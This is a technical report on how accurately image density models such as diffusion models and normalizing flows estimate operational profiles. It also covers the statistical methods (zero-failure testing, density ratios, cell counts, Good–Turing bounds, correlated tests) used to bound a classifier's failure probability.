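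For real photographs, researchers usually report bits per dimension on new images, a score that adds the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the unknown entropy of the images. If the entropy were known, Pinsker's inequality would turn the divergence into a limit on the total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

The divergence here is measured in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. To guarantee a total variation distance of at most 0.1, the divergence must be at most 0.02 nats, or 0.029 bits per image. An ImageNet64 image has 12,288 values, so this guarantee requires the model's score to be within about 0.000002 bits per dimension of the entropy.

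| Excess over the entropy, in bits per dimension | Excess in bits per image | Pinsker's limit on total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000023 | 0.029 | 0.1 |
| 0.00023 | 2.9 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 123 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 6,144 | 46 |

Total variation never exceeds 1, so the bounds in the last two rows are uninformative. Researchers usually report scores to two decimal places, and the rounding error alone is enough to push the bound above 1.

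Published scores are hard to compare because they depend on choices that can shift them by far more than these margins. Guth and colleagues estimate that the downsizing method shifts scores by about 0.3 bits, converting a continuous density into probabilities for whole brightness levels by 0.1 to 0.5 bits, and the formula that computes the density from a diffusion model by up to 0.5 bits.

The last of these is more than a convention, because the formulas would all agree if the network's scores at different noise levels were consistent with a single density. When the formulas disagree by half a bit per dimension, the same trained network implies densities that differ by an average of 6,144 bits per image, and at most one of those densities can be correct.

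Comparing models reveals little about how accurately they estimate the density. No model can score below the entropy, so if two models were tested under identical conditions, the difference between their scores would be a lower limit on the worse model's divergence from the true distribution. The model of Guth and colleagues scores about 4,500 bits per image worse than the best earlier model in their comparison, but the conditions were not identical, so even this lower limit is unreliable.

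A model can be right about everything an assessor cares about even when the guarantee is empty. Suppose a model is perfect except that it overestimates the standard deviation of independent Gaussian camera noise by 9%. This error raises its average negative log-likelihood by about 0.01 bits per value, or more than 120 bits per image. The total variation distance is then almost 1, because 12,288 values are enough to tell the two noise levels apart. But the model could still give every kind of scene the right probability.

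The opposite error, making a kind of image too rare, barely affects the score. If one image in 1,000 shows fog and the model makes it one in 10,000, the divergence grows by only 0.002 bits per image. That is less than 0.0000002 bits per dimension, far too small to show up in a published score. The score mostly measures how well a model predicts fine detail, so it is little help to an assessor, who mainly needs to know how common different scenes are.

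### Likelihood training on a manifold

The same imbalance can cause models trained to maximise likelihood, such as variational autoencoders and normalizing flows, to learn the wrong density. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues call this problem manifold overfitting.

Take the noiseless turntable photographs again, and a model that spreads probability in a thin Gaussian band around their loop. Let *q* be the model's density along the loop and *σ* the width of the band. The log density at a photograph *x* is then roughly

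$$\log q(x) - (D-1)\log\!\big(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\big),$$

where *D* is the pixel dimension, 49,152. As *σ* approaches zero, this grows without limit for any *q* that is positive along the loop. A model can therefore reach an arbitrarily high likelihood while getting the distribution of angles wrong.

The model's score is far more sensitive to the width of the band than to the distribution of angles. If all angles are equally likely but the model puts 90% of its probability on half of them, it loses 0.74 bits per photograph. Making the band 0.001% narrower gains the same amount. At any fixed width, the correct distribution of angles still scores best, but training can always raise the score further by narrowing the band.

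Stored images have whole-number brightness levels, and many researchers add uniform random noise within each level before training. The data then fill a small volume around each image, so the likelihood can no longer grow without limit. The noise does not remove the imbalance between fine detail and content.

Diffusion models avoid the worst of the problem because they learn from noisy images, which have an ordinary density in pixel space. Another remedy is to train an autoencoder and then model the density of its codes. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues show that this approximately minimises a Wasserstein distance to the true distribution, and they use the result to help explain why diffusion models in latent space work so well. But a small Wasserstein distance does not guarantee an accurate estimate of a classifier's failure rate.

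### High density and high frequency

Even a perfect density can mislead an assessor who reads it as a measure of how common an image is. Guth and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Suppose that images of kind *i* have frequency $f_i$ and spread evenly over a region of volume $V_i$. Their density is $f_i/V_i$. In *D* dimensions the volume is roughly $r_i^D$, where $r_i$ is the region's typical width, so

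$$-\log p_i = D\log r_i - \log f_i.$$

The average density of a type of image is its frequency divided by the volume of the region it occupies, and small differences in how much each pixel varies compound into enormous differences in volume. If pictures of foliage vary 10% more than pictures of sky in each of 4,096 pixels, their region is more than $10^{169}$ times as large. Even if foliage were a million times as common, sky would have more than $10^{163}$ times the density.

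The densities Guth and colleagues estimated for real images show the same pattern. Across the 50,000 test images of ImageNet64, the highest density was about $10^{14{,}000}$ times the lowest. The images with the highest density show small objects on blank backgrounds, while those with the lowest are full of texture. Both kinds appear in an ordinary test set, so an image with an extremely low density may still belong to a common kind.

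This helps explain a well-known failure that Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019. Models trained on the varied photographs of CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers of SVHN, which were not in their training data, than to CIFAR-10 images. Guth and colleagues cite a related 2025 report by Rafał Karczewski and colleagues about diffusion models. House numbers are smoother than most photographs, so they take up far less volume. A model could assign all house numbers a total probability of $10^{-50}$ and still have a higher density there than at its own training images.

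In 2024 Hamidreza Kamkari and colleagues, who also introduced FLIPD, gave a geometric version of this explanation. They argued that a model can have a high density near a low-dimensional set of unfamiliar images yet almost never generate one, because the set contains very little probability. They proposed checking the local dimension as well as the likelihood. In 2020 Joan Serrà and colleagues suggested correcting the likelihood for an image's complexity, measured by the size of its compressed file.

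Both remedies are for detecting unfamiliar images, and neither estimates how often a familiar kind of image occurs. Even detection remains unreliable in principle. Guth and colleagues warn that their training does not control the density away from the data, and they say all current models of this type share this limitation.

In principle, an assessor can calculate how frequent a kind of image is by adding up the density over the region those images occupy. But a 10% error in the frequency corresponds to an error of only about 0.0001 decibels per pixel in the log density of a 64 × 64 greyscale image. (Guth and colleagues give 0.0002, which corresponds to an error of about 26%.) Their two networks differed by about 0.1 decibels per pixel, roughly a thousand times more. Errors of that size make the calculated frequencies unreliable unless they are nearly the same for every image.

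### When diffusion models memorise

A diffusion model that fits its training images perfectly can only reproduce them, so its density is useless for predicting new images. Recent work explains fairly well why large models rarely achieve a perfect fit.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale faces of 32 × 32 pixels. They counted a generated face as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. A network with 4 million parameters generated good faces after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the set. It began to copy after about 300 steps per training image, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and nearly 10 million for the largest set.

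Bonnaire and colleagues found that the delay before a network starts copying its training images grows in proportion to the number of images, even when every training step uses all of them. The delay is therefore not simply a result of training on each image less often. They attribute it to the shape of the score that fits the training images exactly. Part of this score is smooth and close to the true score, and part is jagged and specific to the sample. Networks tend to learn smooth functions first, so for a period they have learned the smooth part but not the jagged part.

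Larger networks go through both stages sooner. In the experiments with faces, both times were inversely proportional to the network's width. Marion and Wu trained networks with 3 million to 201 million parameters on up to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and likewise found that larger networks memorised sooner. But before memorising, the larger networks generated images whose distribution was closer to the real one. Choosing a smaller network to prevent memorisation can therefore make the density estimate less accurate.

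Theorists can also predict the model size at which memorisation takes over, at least for artificial data. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) used mixtures of Gaussians, whose ideal denoiser has an exact formula. The researchers compared its training loss with that of a denoiser that stores as many training examples as the model has room for. They predicted that a trained model would memorise once storing examples gave the lower loss, and their experiments supported this.

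Even if training stops before the model starts copying its training data, the density may still be inaccurate. Bonnaire and colleagues also analysed a simplified network on Gaussian data, where they knew the true score. The squared error in the learned score remaining before memorisation began shrank only in proportion to about $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training samples, so halving the error took about four times as many samples.

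Marion and Wu also found that in some of their runs, the distance between generated and real images fell, rose and fell again, which nobody had predicted. During the rise, the training loss was low even though the generated distribution was far from the real one. They cannot explain this pattern and did not see it in similar experiments on ImageNet. They think researchers have largely settled why large diffusion models do not memorise, and should now study what the models learn before memorisation begins.

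### Rare images

These tests provide the least evidence about rare images, for which an assessor would most like to use a density model. If one image in 10,000 shows a street in fog, a training set of 100,000 contains about ten of them. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that networks trained on only ten images copied them. The other 99,990 images may help, because a foggy street has much in common with a clear one, but they may also cause the network to model fog as a slight variation on clear weather and misestimate how often it occurs. Average denoising error barely distinguishes these cases, because foggy streets contribute so little to it.

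A direct test would compare the frequencies that a model predicts with the frequencies in new data. An assessor can do this without the density, by generating 100,000 pictures, collecting 100,000 new photographs, and sorting both sets into kinds. If the model is accurate, a kind with a frequency of one in 1,000 should appear about 100 times in each set, give or take about 10. Neither the two-network experiments nor the likelihood scores make this comparison.

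Sorting errors limit how rare a kind of image the test can cover. If an automatic sorter labels one clear street in 1,000 as foggy, it will find about ten false cases for every real one when only one street in 10,000 is foggy. The number of photographs also limits the test. Finding about 100 examples of a kind that occurs once in a million images takes 100 million photographs, and an assessor who had sorted that many could estimate the frequency by counting, without any model.

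A model is therefore most useful for frequencies too low to count, which this test cannot check. An assessor could partly address this by training on a small sample and testing on a much larger one. With 100,000 training images and 10 million test images, they could check the predicted frequency of kinds of image that occur once in 100,000, which would appear about once in the training set. If those predictions were accurate for many different kinds, that would be evidence that the network's assumptions suit these images, though only down to about that frequency.

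## How accurate a density estimate a reliability claim needs

An assessor uses the density of images only to calculate *λ*, the probability of misclassification per input. An error in the estimated density can change *λ* a great deal or not at all, depending on where the classifier fails. For many claims, the assessor can avoid estimating the density.

### From density error to failure probability

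Let *F* be the set of images that the classifier mislabels, *P* the true operational profile and *Q* an estimate of it. The integral that Zhao and colleagues use to define *λ* is the probability of *F*. The true value is therefore *P(F)*, and an assessor who knew *F* exactly would calculate *Q(F)*. The definition of total variation distance then gives

$$|P(F) - Q(F)| \;\le\; \sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)| \;=\; \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

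To claim from this bound alone that *λ* is below 1 in 10,000, the assessor needs a total variation distance well below 0.0001, because the distance and the calculated failure probability must add up to less than 0.0001. By the rate formula, an error of 0.0001 in 26 dimensions at a smoothness of 2 takes about $0.0001^{-15} = 10^{60}$ images. A smoothness of 8 still takes about $10^{21}$. Both figures are for a known manifold. Tang and Yang proved that no number of images guarantees a small total variation distance if the manifold is unknown.

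The requirement is this strict because the bound covers every possible failure set, including the one for which errors in the density estimate change *λ* the most. Suppose an estimate is 10% too low on half of all images and 10% too high on the other half. Its total variation distance from the truth is 0.05, which is 500 times the allowance. If the classifier's failures are split evenly between the halves, the errors cancel and the estimate of *λ* is exact. If all the failures fall in the half with the low estimate, a true *λ* of 0.0001 is estimated as 0.00009. The error in *λ* reaches 0.05 only if the classifier mislabels every image in one half and none in the other.

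A limit on the relative error is therefore more useful. If the estimated density is within 10% of the true density everywhere, *λ* is also within 10% of its true value. Where the density is around 1, this takes the same $10^{15}$ images as before. Where the density is around 0.01, a 10% relative error is an absolute error of only 0.001, and a similar calculation gives more than $10^{40}$ images. If the classifier fails mostly on rare images, the estimate has to be accurate in these low-density regions, which require the most images.

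These calculations also assume that the assessor knows which images the classifier gets wrong, which nobody can work out from a density alone. People have to label images to find out, and a random sample of labelled images can support the claim without a density estimate.

### Testing without a density

Suppose an assessor draws *N* images at random from deployment, has people label them, and finds that the classifier got every one right. If its failure probability were *q*, the chance of this result would be $(1-q)^N$. The assessor can reject any value of *q* for which that chance is below *α*, and has a confidence of 1 − *α* in the remaining values. The largest remaining value satisfies

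$$(1-q)^N = \alpha, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N = \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{q}.$$

For *q* = 0.0001 and *α* = 0.05, *N* is 29,956, so about 30,000 images without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. The number of dimensions and the smoothness of the density do not affect *N*, because the test uses only whether each answer was right.

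Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, list the conditions that the safety standard IEC 61508 attaches to such tests. The tests must be independent, follow the same distribution as actual use, and number more than 100. None may fail, and the testers must be able to detect any failure. Their example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station whose computer-based protection system underwent 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of 1 failure in 1,000. By the formula, 5,000 successes give that claim a confidence of 99.3%.

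A classifier has to be much more reliable than the claim to have a good chance of passing. One with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of classifying 30,000 images without a mistake. An even chance requires a failure probability of about 1 in 43,000, and a 95% chance about 1 in 580,000. In nuclear protection, engineers correct the software after a failure and test it again from the beginning. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) points out that nobody can repair a neural network this way, because there is no faulty line of code to find, and that it will always make some mistakes. An assessor can allow for a few failures by fixing the permitted number in advance and testing more images.

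| Failures permitted | Images needed to claim 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |
| 10 | 170,000 |

The labels have to be very accurate. If reviewers overlook half of the classifier's mistakes, 30,000 apparent successes support a claimed failure rate of only 1 in 5,000. If they mislabel one image in 1,000, the test produces about 30 false failures, and somebody has to recheck each one. In driving, the right answer may not be observable. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* considers a monitor that can intervene in a car's planned movement. If the monitor makes the car brake and there is no crash, the braking may still have been unnecessary, so assessors have to simulate what would have happened without it.

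The same paper examines how much a single failure should reduce an assessor's confidence. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the monitor meets its design target, and then calculates with the least favourable prior distribution that fits them. In one example, the monitor makes about $9 \times 10^{11}$ correct decisions and then one mistake. The assessor needs about $10^{10}$ further successes to return to 95% confidence if the log records only that a failure occurred, but about $10^{13}$ if it also records whether the mistake was a false alarm or a missed danger.

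With weaker prior beliefs, no number of successes is enough, because the least favourable prior can assume that a good monitor almost never makes that type of mistake. Even one such mistake is then decisive evidence that the monitor is not good. An assessor who ignores the type of failure can therefore be too optimistic, even when using a method designed to be conservative.

### Uses for a density ratio

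Direct testing gives a result for one profile. If the profile changes, the assessor can reuse old test results by weighting each image by the density ratio $r(x) = p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[I(x)\,r(x)\big],$$

where *I(x)* is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Wiesbrock illustrates the idea with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs finds an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses the opposite mix finds 86%. Weighting either set of results by the actual proportions in Germany, about three dogs to four cats, gives 90.7%.

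A density ratio can be much simpler than the two densities. Suppose the share of night images rises from 10% to 50%, but the distributions within night images and within day images stay the same. The ratio of the new density to the old is then 5 for every night image and 5/9 for every day image, however complicated the two densities are, because the fine detail cancels. A network trained to distinguish old images from new ones can estimate the ratio directly. If it trains on equal numbers of both and gives an image a 5/6 probability of being new, the estimated ratio is 5.

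Weighting makes a sample less informative. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i r(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i r(x_i)^2},$$

which is about 10,800 for 30,000 images in this example. If the new profile includes a kind of image that never occurred in the old tests, no weighting can help.

An assessor also needs density ratios when testers choose images for their difficulty. The test results can contribute to an estimate of *λ* only if the assessor weights each image by its operational density divided by the density with which the testers chose it.

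Representative tests can also come from a written model of the conditions of use. In Wiesbrock's method, engineers list the features of a scene, such as the weather, the track and the signals on a railway, and the options for each. They specify how common each option is and how the options depend on one another. An algorithm uses these specifications to build a joint distribution, from which testers draw test cases. The method can include rare combinations that no camera has recorded. But the probabilities come partly from the engineers' judgement, and collecting more images corrects them only if somebody compares the model with the images.

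### Counting images in cells

A middle course is to divide images into a moderate number of recognisable kinds and estimate only how common each kind is. Let there be *K* such cells with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$. In a random sample of *n* images, the observed share of cell *i* typically differs from $p_i$ by about $\sqrt{p_i/n}$. The sum of these errors over all cells is largest when the cells are equally likely, so the summed absolute error *e* satisfies

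$$e \;\lesssim\; \sum_{i=1}^K \sqrt{\frac{p_i}{n}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{K}{n}}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad n \approx \frac{K}{e^2}.$$

For 1,000 cells and an error of 0.01, this is 10 million images. The images do not need labels for the classifier's task, but a person or program has to sort them into cells.

If nothing is known about the cells' failure rates, a summed error of 0.01 can change *λ* by as much as 0.005, which is 50 times the claim of 1 in 10,000. If every cell's failure rate lies between 0 and 0.001, the change is at most 0.000005. But showing that one cell's rate is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 labelled images without a failure, so 1,000 cells take 3 million, 100 times as many as the direct test needs. The approach is therefore worthwhile mainly when the assessor expects to reuse the results for several profiles.

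The figure of 10 million is a worst case because it covers all possible failure rates at once. For one classifier whose cell failure rates are known, the errors in the shares of different cells partly cancel. If those failure rates are at most 0.001 and *λ* is 0.0001, estimating the shares from 30,000 images gives *λ* with a standard deviation of less than 0.000002.

Detecting a change in a profile also takes fewer images than estimating the profile. The chi-squared statistic, the usual test of whether counts match known probabilities, has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2K}$ for $K$ cells when the profile has not changed. If the absolute changes in the cell probabilities sum to *e*, the statistic rises by at least $n e^2$ on average, where $n$ is the number of images. For 1,000 cells and a change of 0.01, this increase exceeds three standard deviations at about 1.3 million images.

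The drawback of large cells is that the failure rate can vary inside them. Suppose a single cell contains all night images, and a classifier mislabels 1% of those taken in rain and 0.01% of those taken in dry weather. If 10% of the test images in the cell show rain, the measured failure rate is 0.00109. If half of the night images in operation show rain, the true rate is 0.00505. Counting the images in each cell doesn't reveal this change, because the cell's probability stays the same. Splitting the cell by weather solves this problem, but every further distinction multiplies the number of cells. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 cells. Twenty give about a million, which require $10^{10}$ images at an error of 0.01.

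Some cells may also contain no images. I. J. Good published an estimate of their total probability in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The estimate is $N_1/n$, where $N_1$ is the number of cells that contain exactly one image. An image picked at random from the $n$ has probability $N_1/n$ of being alone in its cell. If we treat it as a new image, $N_1/n$ estimates the chance that a new image would fall in a cell that the other $n - 1$ images missed. If 200 cells each contain exactly one of 100,000 images, the estimate is 0.002. Treating every image in the unseen cells as a failure would add 0.002 to *λ*, which is 20 times the claim.

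A confidence bound has to allow for chance variation in $N_1$. Replacing one image in the sample changes $N_1$ by at most two. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about such quantities, then implies that with confidence 1 − *α* the average unseen probability for samples of this size is at most

$$\frac{N_1}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}}.$$

At 95% confidence, the second term is 0.0008 even with 10 million images, which is too large to support a claim of 1 in 10,000. An assessor who fixes the list of cells in advance can get a tighter bound. A given group of cells with total probability *u* contains none of the *n* images with probability at most $e^{-un}$. *K* cells form $2^K$ possible groups, so the probability that all *n* images miss any group with total probability at least *u* is at most $2^K e^{-un}$. With 1,000 cells and 10 million images, the unseen cells have a total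 probability of at most 0.00007 at 95% confidence.

Neither calculation helps when the cells are very small. Zhao and colleagues, for example, divide the compressed CIFAR-10 images into cells, probably hundreds of trillions of them. If nearly every image is alone in its cell, the Good–Turing estimate is that nearly all the probability lies in cells without data.

### Bounds for an uncertain profile

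Bishop and Povyakalo derive a bound on the failure probability that holds even if the tests did not follow the operational profile. Suppose that cell *i* has an unknown failure rate $q_i$ and that the classifier passes all $n_i$ tests in it. The chance of seeing no failure in any cell is at most $\exp(-\sum_i q_i n_i)$. At confidence 1 − *α*, the assessor can therefore restrict attention to failure rates for which $\sum_i q_i n_i \le \ln(1/\alpha)$. Within this limit, the overall failure probability $\sum_i p_i q_i$ is highest when all the failures occur in the cell with the fewest tests relative to its probability. This gives

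$$\lambda \;\le\; \max_i\left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

If the tests match the profile, the bound is the same as for direct testing. In the example where night images rise from 10% to 50%, the bound is five times higher, so 30,000 tests give the same bound as 6,000 tests that match the profile. The effective sample size for the same change was 10,800, but that figure does not account for the possibility that all the failures happen at night.

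The bound is most sensitive to underestimating how common a rarely tested class is. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, 3,000 tests in five classes bound the probability of failure at about 0.001 with 95% confidence. One class received only 6 tests because it was expected to make up 0.2% of demands. If it actually makes up 10.2%, the exact bound rises to 0.040, and the formula gives 0.051. Adding 300 tests in that class lowers the worst case to 0.0022. Adding 300 in every class preserves the original bound as long as no class's share of demands rises by more than 10 percentage points.

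Suppose images are divided into 1,000 cells, none of which will ever make up more than 1% of the inputs. The distribution of images within each cell must also stay the same. By the formula, if a classifier passes 300 tests in every cell, the assessor can claim with 95% confidence that its failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000 for every such profile. This takes 300,000 labelled images, but the assessor does not have to estimate the profile. However, a single failure invalidates the claim, and if failures are equally likely in all cells, a classifier needs a failure probability of about 1 in 6 million to have a 95% chance of passing every test.

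*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) describes an earlier method that needs no cells. It adjusts a reliability bound according to how often each segment of a program's code runs under the new profile. In some cases, one bound holds for every possible profile. The method is less useful for a typical neural network, which runs the same code on every image.

Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020), in *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty*, consider worst-case bounds expensive and propose a Bayesian estimate instead. They describe the uncertain cell probabilities by a Dirichlet distribution, the standard choice for a set of proportions, and each cell's failure rate by a beta distribution. They update both with observations from operation. If the assessor initially treats all possible failure rates as equally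 likely, a cell with $r_i$ failures in $n_i$ inputs has an expected failure rate of $(1+r_i)/(2+n_i)$. The overall estimate is the average of these rates, weighted by the expected cell probabilities.

They tested the method on five web services that process text. When the operational profile was stable but differed from the one used in testing, adding data from operation reduced the average error in the estimated failure probability from 0.024 to 0.005. But the true failure probabilities were between 0.04 and 0.25, so the experiment does not show how the method performs for probabilities near 1 in 10,000.

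The starting assumption becomes a serious problem when there are many cells. Suppose a classifier passes 30,000 tests, 30 in each of 1,000 cells. Each cell has an expected failure rate of 1/32, so the overall estimate is about 3%. If all 30,000 tests were in a single cell, the estimate would be about 1 in 30,000. The estimates differ because the method treats the cells' failure rates as independent, so success in one cell is no evidence about the others. Pietrantuono and colleagues acknowledge this assumption as a limitation. With many cells, an assessor would need a prior that relates their failure rates, and would have to justify it.

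### Correlated frames and changing profiles

Both direct testing and cell counts require independent images, but neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. If the correlation between outcomes *k* frames apart is $\rho^k$, the average over *n* frames is about as precise as the average over

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent images. Suppose a camera records 30 frames a second and the correlation falls by a factor of 2.7 every ten seconds. Then *ρ* is 0.9967, and an hour of video, with 108,000 frames, is worth 180 independent images. Reaching 30,000 takes 18 million frames, or about 167 hours.

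This formula is only a rough guide to a test without failures, because such a test provides no data on how long a failure lasts. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a model with two unknown numbers. One is the overall failure probability, *x*, and the other is the probability Λ that a failure follows immediately after another. The chance of *n* successes in a row is

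$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{x(1-\Lambda)}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

Suppose a classifier fails on 1% of frames, and its failures come in episodes, such as foggy nights, that last a million frames (about nine hours) on average. It then has a 98% chance of getting through a million consecutive frames without a mistake. If failures were independent across frames, that chance would be practically zero.

Salako and Zhao ask the assessor to state in advance how confident they are that the tests are independent, and then calculate the least confidence the results can justify. They find that if the assessor's initial confidence is too low, further successes eventually reduce it, because a very long run without failure can also come from a system that fails rarely but for long periods. Their 2022 paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*,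 covers the case with no failures, where assuming independence can make claims far too optimistic. A similar effect appears in the 2026 paper on the monitor when its model allows for two types of failure.

Selecting frames at random is a better remedy than recording for longer. If the assessor picks 30,000 frames at random from everything a fleet of cars recorded in a year, the picks are independent samples of that year's footage, even though neighbouring frames in the footage are not independent of each other. The result applies to that year, and whether it applies to the next depends on how much the profile changes.

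A change in the profile can alter *λ* by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new profiles. If one image in 1,000 is now of a kind absent from the old profile, and the classifier always gets that kind wrong, then whatever the earlier tests showed, *λ* rises by about 0.001, which is ten times the claimed 1 in 10,000.

Change also limits how accurately an assessor can estimate the current profile. Suppose there are 1,000 cells and a million new images a day, and the profile drifts steadily, with absolute changes across the cells summing to 0.001 a day. Counts from the last *T* days have a sampling error of about $\sqrt{0.001/T}$ and an error from drift of about 0.0005*T*. The total is smallest at ten days, when it is 0.015, so reaching an error of 0.01 requires more images per day or a model of the drift.

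Pietrantuono and colleagues choose the period automatically by fitting several versions of their model to histories of different lengths and using the one that best predicts the latest observations. In experiments with a moderate change of profile, the average error in the failure probability was 0.048 without operational data, 0.029 with all of it and 0.005 with the automatically chosen period. After a larger change, the average error with the automatically chosen period was 0.019.

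An assessor can also respond to a change in the operational profile by running more tests. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) monitors the profile and updates an upper bound on risk whenever it changes. It describes three strategies: running enough extra tests to keep the risk at its previous level, running a fixed number to keep lowering it, and combining the two. For an image classifier, the extra tests would need newly labelled images of the kinds that have become more common. Until people have labelled them, the assessor has to accept the higher bound or restrict where the classifier operates.
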